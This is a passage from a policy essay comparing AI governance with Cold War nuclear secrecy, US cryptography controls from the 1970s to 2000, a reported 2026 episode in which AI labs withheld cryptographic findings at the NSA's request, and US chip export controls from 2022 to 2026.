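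It was not the only such case. Secrecy News, which had said it was, issued a correction after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's classification office, remembered at least one other, also involving laser enrichment. A former director, Bryan Siebert, recalled that officials had considered some laser fusion technology from a private company, KMS Fusion, to be classified in the early 1970s. Weston-Dawkes also spoke of a "long history" of officials approaching private researchers whose work might need review, so the government used its influence more often than the number of formal cases suggests.

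The correction also separates cases like SILEX from cases like Morland's. Morland rediscovered something that government scientists already knew and had kept secret, while the developers of SILEX produced something new. Private inventions like SILEX were rare in nuclear technology but would be common in AI.

Officials have also limited their own authority to classify private work. Under rules adopted in 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can determine that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. Work on SILEX continued after it was classified, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build an enrichment plant in North Carolina that would use the process, FAS reported.

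### A model that gives away bomb designs

The existing Act may already apply to some AI models. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson consider a model that tells a user how to build a nuclear weapon. They think the answer could well count as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources, because Warren treated Morland's synthesis in much the same way. The energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine what the model produces.

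Their analysis depends heavily on how the developer distributes the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be born secret. Filters are much harder to maintain on an open-weight model. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if users can extract nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights themselves may have been secret from the moment training put the information there.

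The Act also requires intent or a reason to believe that the information will cause injury. Warren inferred the defendants' reason to believe largely from the danger of the article. A court could draw the same inference about an AI company, and could do so more easily if the company had publicly warned that its models might soon help people build weapons, as Anthropic did in October 2024. Developers would then have a reason not to study and report such risks, because doing so would supply evidence against them.

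Zhang and Henderson compare AI models with John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using public information. They write that the government classified his work. They expected the legal risk to grow as models approached the ability of a physics student, a level that models are now well past.

Even so, Zhang and Henderson are probably too confident in seeing a "high chance" of liability. Their prediction depends on one trial judge's untested opinion about an author who knew what his article contained. A developer may not know what somebody could extract from a model, and can't check properly without people cleared to know the secrets. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if the average person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear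 secrets, and suggest intervening further downstream. Controls on fissile material already do this for nuclear weapons.

Used this way, the Act would apply to AI only where a model deals with nuclear weapons. But it could widely affect open-weight models, because publishing a model might be unlawful if it contained a few secret facts that nobody could reliably remove, even if millions of people would use it for other things.

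### A law to classify AI research

Making AI research itself secret would require a new law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how such a law would fare in court. They regard classification as a sound way to restrict dangerous AI, so they aren't describing its legal weaknesses in order to oppose it.

Mark and Scher begin with what the First Amendment protects. Engineers write training algorithms as text, discuss them with colleagues and learn them in graduate courses. Because algorithms communicate ideas between people, courts would probably treat them as speech, at least in an academic setting, though commercial research may receive less protection. Model weights are different because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, relying partly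 on a 1990s ruling about encryption software. They acknowledge the counterargument that a language model's function is itself expressive, so function and expression are hard to separate. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

If they are right, the Constitution gives the most protection to the part of AI most like nuclear science and the least to the part most like a finished weapon. A government might therefore find it easier to restrict the release of a powerful model than to stop a professor from explaining how to train one.

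Classifying research would lead to what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. Classification does not stop a determined publisher, as the Pentagon Papers showed, so the government would eventually have to ask a court for an injunction. It would then have to prove that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 it could point to weapons it had already tested. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and they doubted that speculative risks, even existential ones, would be enough.

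The government could also prosecute after a disclosure, but a trial may expose more of the secret that the prosecution is meant to protect. Officials therefore often handle leaks administratively, and prosecutions over Restricted Data have been very rare. The administrative approach works tolerably well for employees with a clearance to lose, but it gives the government little leverage over a graduate student or a start-up.

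Licensing the release of models would face a lower legal barrier. Courts can uphold a licensing system if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher also cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States, so courts may accept a more distant danger as a reason to limit speech.

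Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for writing a classification law. Congress defined the secret category in a statute, applied it to academics and companies as well as government staff, attached criminal penalties, and provided a route to declassification. In 1954 it loosened the test for release from whether publication would adversely affect security to whether it posed an "undue risk". Classifying AI research would need equally explicit authority from Congress, because courts now expect an agency to have a clear mandate before it decides questions of great economic or political importance, and no agency has one for AI research.

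Mark and Scher are less convincing about what nuclear secrecy achieved. They suggest its success may be indirect, noting that there have been no widely publicized reports of a non-state group possessing a nuclear weapon. Control of fissile material explains that record at least as well. They admit that AI has much lower physical barriers and that the internet makes secrecy harder to enforce. In early 2023, secret military documents circulated in Discord chat rooms despite a clearance system that most AI researchers have never been part of.

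### How many people secrecy would touch

If Congress copied the 1954 definition and made all data on the design, production or use of advanced AI models secret from the moment it was created, the law would cover lecture notes, conference papers, programming libraries and the internal documents of any company that adapts a large model for its customers. Many thousands of people could no longer lawfully discuss information they already had, some of it learned in a classroom. The Cold War definition was worded just as broadly, but most of the people who knew sensitive information worked in government plants or for a few contractors, and had accepted secrecy as a condition of the job.

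Nuclear secrecy also began after physicists had published freely on fission before the war, and the Act mainly hid later work on weapons and production. An AI law could likewise leave existing textbooks alone and cover only new discoveries. But a better way to train a model, unlike most nuclear discoveries, is useful far outside its own industry. Keeping it secret would therefore sacrifice much greater benefits, and many more people would have a reason to resist the secrecy or rediscover the method.

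The best reply is that only a few dangerous methods need to be secret. Nuclear law already takes this approach to new ways of enriching uranium. Researchers may develop methods other than gaseous diffusion and centrifuges without secrecy until they show "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of fissile material, at which point the work must be classified. A similar rule for AI might leave nearly all research open but classify, say, a technique that greatly reduced the compute needed to train a dangerous model. This would be much less restrictive than the outright research bans in one draft treaty on superintelligence, and the leading companies already have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret.

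The narrow version is clearly better than the broad one, and it might even satisfy a court if the government had strong evidence about a particular method. But officials would have difficulty finding those methods in time. It is clear whether an enrichment process separates useful amounts of uranium, while the danger of a training technique may become apparent only after someone has combined it with others and run it on a large scale. In a 1972 notice, the Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to report as soon as a process had been demonstrated. Few people had anything to report. A similar notice for AI would apply to every university department and software company that trains models, and officials would have to read through a lot of harmless work to find the few results worth hiding.

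## Code that the state could not keep secret: cryptography from 1977 to 2026

During the Cold War, American officials tried to keep control of research in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, but they eventually failed. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the field belonged almost entirely to governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, employed most of the Americans who understood it. Then banks and computer companies began to need encryption for their own data, and university researchers began studying it openly. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)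 devised RSA, a complete encryption system based on that idea.

Encryption has no equivalent of fissile material. It requires only an ordinary computer and a description of the method, which fits in a journal article. So the government could only try to control patents, exports and the information itself, and it tried all three between 1977 and 2000.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

American law classed encryption as a weapon, so exporters needed a State Department licence for encryption devices and technical data about them. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of the new cryptography research, to warn that researchers might be breaking the arms export rules when they published or spoke at conferences open to foreigners. Meyer worked for the NSA but wrote as an ordinary member of the institute, and the agency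 denied prompting the letter.

The letter frightened people for a few months. The MIT group stopped mailing out its paper on RSA while lawyers reviewed the matter, although thousands of *Scientific American* readers had asked for copies. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers doubted that the university could protect the students. The government prosecuted no one. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government kept the rules anyway, so researchers still couldn't be sure whether they could legally publish their work.

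Patent law gave officials a stronger power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office could withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, even if the inventor had never worked for the government. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, described a system with almost no supervision. The Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order whenever a defence agency's head believed that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", and it could not challenge that opinion. Agency heads had delegated this judgement to much lower-ranking officials. For two decades after 1958, between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at a time, and no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims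 since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders the military had requested.

In April 1978 the NSA used the Act to impose secrecy orders on two "John Does", the defence officials' term for inventors outside the classified world. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band radios. The orders barred them from discussing their work, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. Both men went to the press, and Davida's university protested. The agency dropped the order against Davida within about two months and the one against Nicolai in October.

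Apart from the publicity, the Act suited cryptography badly because it caught only people who had told the government what they were doing. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's new ship paint and defy them to copy it soon, but that they could learn everything from a patent application. Controlling the application therefore protects the secret of the paint. But a cryptographer can give a method away in a lecture, and an academic gains more from publishing than from a patent. The House Committee on Government Operations observed that outside inventors could publish without protection or apply for a patent and risk losing their ideas to the government. A law requiring AI researchers to report dangerous discoveries would have the same weakness if reporting led to a ban on using them.

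### Asking for papers in advance

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion, arguing publicly that open research could damage the agency's work. In 1981, a study group of academics recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publishing them. The agency could suggest changes, which authors were free to ignore. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented.

Some researchers cooperated, and the agency objected to few of the papers it saw. The arrangement gave the NSA an early view of the field and probably some goodwill, but it worked only if everyone who held a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the agency's request, not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had spoken for in 1977. A reviewer gave the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

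### Zimmermann's program and the government's chip

By 1991 personal computers were powerful enough to run strong encryption. That year Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with public-key methods. He hurried to release it because a Senate bill proposed that communications companies be able to give the government the readable text of messages. Friends put PGP on American computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries.

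Federal investigators began to examine Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or saying why. A prosecution would have been awkward, since he had given PGP to Americans and other people had carried it overseas. The investigation brought him three years of worry and legal fees and no doubt discouraged other programmers, but it also made PGP famous. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

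In April 1993 the White House tried to steer the market instead by announcing the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for encrypted telephones. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between two federal agencies. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt it. To make this possible, the chip identified itself by sending a short block of data before each conversation, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

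Officials insisted that Clipper was voluntary, so customers could buy encryption from others without handing the government a key. Foreigners had no reason to want a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the check on the block of data that gave police access was only 16 bits long. A user could try up to 65,536 false blocks until one passed, which took about forty minutes on average on his test equipment. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption without giving the police access. The government itself bought most of the telephones sold, and Clipper had failed commercially by about 1996.

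### Code as speech

Meanwhile, two scholars challenged the export rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment.

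In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one. The judges treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no appeal to a court. The panel's opinion is the best-known ruling that code is speech, but it is not a binding precedent because the full appeals court cancelled it by agreeing to rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing.

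Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export the printed chapter containing a program but required a licence for the same program in electronic form. A trial judge upheld the requirement, reasoning that code mainly performs tasks rather than expresses ideas. In April 2000 another federal appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming. It added that the government could still regulate what code does for a substantial enough interest, such as national security.

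The Junger ruling still stands, but it is narrower than campaigners sometimes claim. It protects text that programmers read, so it may not cover model weights.

### Weak products for export

The export rules lasted longest because they were effective against companies. A professor could post code and risk a lawsuit, but a software company needed to sell abroad legally. In the early 1990s officials agreed to approve mass-market programs quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, while a 128-bit key has too many for anyone to search. Companies such as Netscape sold browsers with strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 borrowed computers to break one message from the weak version in eight days.

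Officials relaxed the export controls in stages. At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. For a while companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the government to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By 1999 foreign firms were selling hundreds of encryption products, American companies were complaining about lost sales, and more than half the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength after a technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers could post encryption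 source code if they notified the government.

The controls partly succeeded. They kept strong encryption out of ordinary products for most of the 1990s, and intelligence agencies presumably read a great deal of traffic they would otherwise have lost. But the controls never denied strong encryption to a capable foreign government, which could write its own. The harm fell mostly on ordinary users, and some of it came years later. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could force a modern connection to use them.

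These controls also reached further into civilian life than nuclear controls did. They applied to anyone who put an encryption program on a website, affected every company that sold a browser abroad, and made millions of foreign customers less secure. People who compare AI to the Cold War usually leave this out. Governments have imposed intrusive controls on privately held technology before, but these controls ended after a few years of pushback from industry and the courts.

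### What AI found in 2026

Cryptography became a national secret again, at least in part, in 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses, while testing unreleased models, in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

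The companies had reported the findings to the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries break an algorithm or merely weaken an assumption behind it.

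*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on 30 November Anthropic had published another discovery, a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that outside cryptographers judged impractical. The company evidently doesn't think that all AI research on codebreaking should be secret, since it published this result, which seemed harmless, while withholding one that might not be.

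In a joint statement on 2 December, three days before the companies spoke, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. The NSA's release, quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), also justified the haste by saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

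Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. On 3 December its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

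### Who chose the secrecy

Later reporting makes the two companies' silence about a dangerous finding look less like the free and responsible choice that the joint statement presents. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traces the private talks back to the summer and is less sure that every company stopped. The companies had told officials that they could plausibly break encryption if they used enough compute.

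According to Geo News, the NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, a first look for itself at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these measures would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers fear that officials could classify their work and then forbid them to see it, much as the defendants in the *Progressive* case could not read a ruling against them.

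The legal basis is the weakest part of these plans. Cryptography has no born-secret rule, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies only to patents. The government can avoid this problem by making a request instead of issuing an order, because a company that agrees has nothing to challenge in court. A request worked on *Scientific American* in 1950 for the same reason. However, the public cannot tell what the government asked for or whether a company could have refused.

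The companies don't agree with everything the agency wants, and their statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman, however, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert who has long criticized the NSA, told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he argues that secrecy also hurts defenders, because organizations that don't know which algorithms are weak may rush through expensive upgrades and break things.

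Outsiders were already guessing at the secret when Soghoian wrote, and he collects several of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that ordinary computers could be used to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of codes used across the web. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard much the same from a source he trusts. These guesses may be wrong, but even a correct guess about the target would not give an attacker the method.

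### Encryption protected its users

Private researchers developed cryptography, companies sold it and anyone could copy it, so in one respect it is a better precedent for AI than uranium. The government lost control of cryptography for reasons that would apply to any published AI method, but losing control of AI might not turn out as well.

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. When a bank adopts a stronger code, its customers are safer and hardly anyone else is worse off, except police and spies who want to intercept messages. The case for control in the 1990s therefore required the public to accept weaker encryption so that officials could read private messages and data. Banks, software companies and civil liberties groups all had reasons to refuse. An AI model that finds new ways to break codes, or helps someone make a pathogen, can hurt people who have never used it. Far fewer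 customers would campaign for the right to buy that ability, and courts that weigh what code does would find a much stronger government interest than they found in *Bernstein* and *Junger*.

With the discoveries of 2026, the companies and the NSA are restricting a means of attack, whereas officials in the 1990s wanted to restrict the means of protection. A short period of secrecy is easy to justify in this case because it has to last only until people replace the weak algorithms. A bomb design, by contrast, remains dangerous for as long as there is fissile material to put in it. Replacing the algorithms does not, however, protect old messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

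How long the secret can last depends on who else can find it. The NSA could halt much of the leading American work by speaking to three companies, but it could never have stopped the programmers who spread PGP that way. Training a frontier model takes enormous compute, so for now few others can make the same discoveries. But two of those companies separately found weaknesses within months, and one of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

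## Chips as the scarce material: US export controls from 2022 to 2026

The NSA could slow AI research on codebreaking by talking to three companies because hardly anyone else had enough compute to do it. Compute may therefore be a bottleneck for AI. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, very few firms can make them, and the United States has tried since 2022 to control who gets them. If it succeeds, controls on AI could stay about as narrow as nuclear controls were after 1964, when companies owned their reactor fuel but the government kept control of the hardest step in making it.

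### The case for treating chips like uranium

The best-known version of the comparison is in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Uranium goes from the mine to a mill and an enrichment plant before it can fuel a reactor or a bomb. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of lower or higher capability. Both sequences are slow, expensive and fairly easy to monitor. Officials track uranium largely by bookkeeping, with serial numbers, inspections, remote cameras and rules on disposal. Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory to the data centre in the same way.

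Chips even have an advantage over uranium as a target for export controls, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, Nvidia in California designs most of those used for AI, and three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory that sits beside them. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods with both civilian and nuclear uses listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports.

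But most of those firms are foreign. Congress could nationalize the nuclear bottleneck in 1946 because it was in Tennessee and Washington state. To control chips, American officials need either allies' cooperation or a law that applies to goods made abroad.

Sastry and colleagues also concede in a footnote that the analogy is inexact. Chips do the processing, so they resemble centrifuges more than uranium, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. Several weaknesses of chip controls follow from this difference.

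### Eight kilograms or 29,000 chips

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make one bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in 1995 that these figures were about eight times too high, because a skilled designer could build a bomb with less. Even 8 kilograms of plutonium would form a ball only nine centimetres across.

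An AI developer needs far more hardware. American rules have often used 10^26 operations as the threshold for a very large training run. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do almost 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of that size would take about 29,000 H100s a hundred days. In terms of quantity, chips are therefore a better bottleneck than plutonium, because a thief could carry enough plutonium for a bomb in a suitcase but nowhere near enough chips to train a frontier model.

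Detection is harder to judge. Radiation monitors at a border can pick up plutonium but not chips. However, 29,000 working chips draw around 40 megawatts, as much as a small town, and need a large building with heavy cooling. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year uses very little power by comparison, and Iran built one inside a mountain. So a big data centre is easier to find than a small enrichment plant, but inspectors can't tell from the outside what its chips are computing, whereas they can measure uranium's enrichment by taking a sample.

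Chips are harder to restrict than bomb-grade uranium without hurting civilian users. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and very few civilian activities need bomb-grade material, so officials can restrict it with little effect on civilians. Chips have no equivalent grade that civilians rarely need. The H100s used to train a dangerous model can also be used to recommend videos, predict protein structures or run a bank's customer service, and the most powerful chips are usually the ones that ordinary businesses most want.

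The greatest difference is that training a model doesn't use up the chips. Each bomb contains its own fissile material, so a state that wants a second bomb needs another significant quantity. A training run uses up electricity and time, but the same chips can then train another model. Because the model doesn't contain the chips, its owner can copy it as often as they like, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Nuclear inspectors can limit the number of bombs by limiting material, whereas chip controls can at most limit who can train the first copy and how many copies they can run at once.

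### From two chips to most of the world

The first controls came in August 2022, when the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. Officials call this an "is informed" letter. It imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a published rule. On 7 October the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published general rules on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American goods were involved.

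BIS had defined the controlled chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another. Nvidia soon sold versions in China with slower connections but the same processing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of these chips.

The October 2023 rules closed that gap by dropping connection speed from the definition. BIS said it intended the two sets of rules to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. It also began requiring licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes.

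In the next round, in December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, to its export controls and claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States (summarized by the law firm Covington in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). BIS argues that a foreign product can fall under American law if American technology or equipment helped to make it, which is true of almost every advanced chip.

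By then TSMC had discovered that it had unknowingly made parts of an AI processor for the Chinese technology company Huawei through an intermediary. So BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging firms new procedures for checking their customers. Under this rule, officials presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer is on an approved list or someone in the supply chain can show otherwise.

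The most ambitious step was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week. Officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. Eighteen close partners could have bought almost freely, embargoed countries such as China could have bought practically nothing, and most other countries would each have received a default allowance of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Large cloud companies could have exceeded that allowance if they met security conditions. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had already created a similar route for foreign data centres, which could qualify in advance as trusted buyers.

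The Diffusion Rule was also the first to treat a model's weights as a controlled export. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not open-weight models, which anyone could already download. This made the rule the closest the United States has come to rationing AI worldwide. It resembles the bargain Klyman and Piliero described in nuclear energy, where countries receive fuel in return for promises.

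The rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies had protested, as had allies placed in the second rank. Countries had accepted unequal treatment over nuclear weapons in a treaty they negotiated and signed, whereas BIS tried to impose it on the buyers of a commercial product through a Federal Register notice.

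### Selling to China after all

BIS announced the repeal long before it replaced the rule, causing a year of confusion. Quartz (2026) reported that some Chinese companies may have used this time to buy advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance stating that firms headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, had needed a licence all along, wherever they were located.

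Meanwhile the administration relaxed the direct controls. In January 2026 it began to review applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 computes as fast as the H100, which officials had kept out of China in 2022, and has more memory. Exporters must have the chips tested in the United States. The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to American customers, and requires buyers to screen their own users to stop unauthorized remote access. A month earlier, President Trump had announced that the government would take a quarter of the revenue.

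Amodei compared this decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The United States never treated plutonium the way it treated chips. Officials weighed American companies' sales and Chinese dependence on American chips against the military risk, and they changed their minds about that balance several times in four years. Controls on a valuable commercial good are always open to this kind of renegotiation.

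### Checking where a chip is

Export officials know where a chip was shipped, but rarely where it is a year later. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined how a chip could help prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within ten milliseconds of sending the message, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen.

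The method doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or require access to its owner's data. But a chip that fails to respond may be in China or may just be switched off, so someone still has to visit the building to check.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. That summer, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained back doors, and the company publicly denied building in any back door or remote off switch. By December it had developed optional location software for its customers. The dispute resembles the one over the Clipper chip in the 1990s, when foreign buyers had no reason to want a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives than telephone buyers did, so location checks are more workable than the Clipper chip was, at least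 until Huawei's chips improve.

A bigger limitation of verification is that a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet while the chip stays at the location listed in its export papers.

### Renting instead of buying

For years, it was legal to give foreign customers remote access to computing power. A law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS confirmed this in 2014. An American company might need a licence to send a server to Beijing, while a data centre elsewhere could provide computing capacity to a customer in Beijing without one.

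BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that they know will supply significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts supplying these companies after buying the chips. Data centres that were already supplying them had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

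"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3. A company cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing across several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

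The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. It exempts American-owned companies in those countries if the exporter files reports. It formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The US government resumed controlling models themselves in June 2026, through an order on model access.

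The most important change for cloud companies is that they must know more about their customers. Suppose a start-up in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100s from a local data centre for three months. The operator must find out where the start-up is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is. It must also check whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the start-up, which could mean examining its investors. If the start-up resells computing time, the operator must identify the actual users, because the rule covers indirect access. It must then add up what its linked sites already supply to such companies, and continue to monitor customers for changes of ownership.

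The operator may even need to know what the customer is computing. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos a person sees, because it doesn't consider them a comparable threat. To rely on this exemption, an operator needs some basis for believing that the customer is using the chips for a recommender system and not to train a large language model. The rule doesn't require operators to read customers' data, but not knowing offers little protection, because "knowledge" under export law includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate failure to ask.

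Banks have carried out similar checks on their customers for decades. The threshold exempts students and small businesses that rent only a few chips, the kind of exclusion Sastry and colleagues recommended, partly to protect privacy. Still, the Atomic Energy Act did not require private power companies to investigate the shareholders of the factories that bought their electricity.

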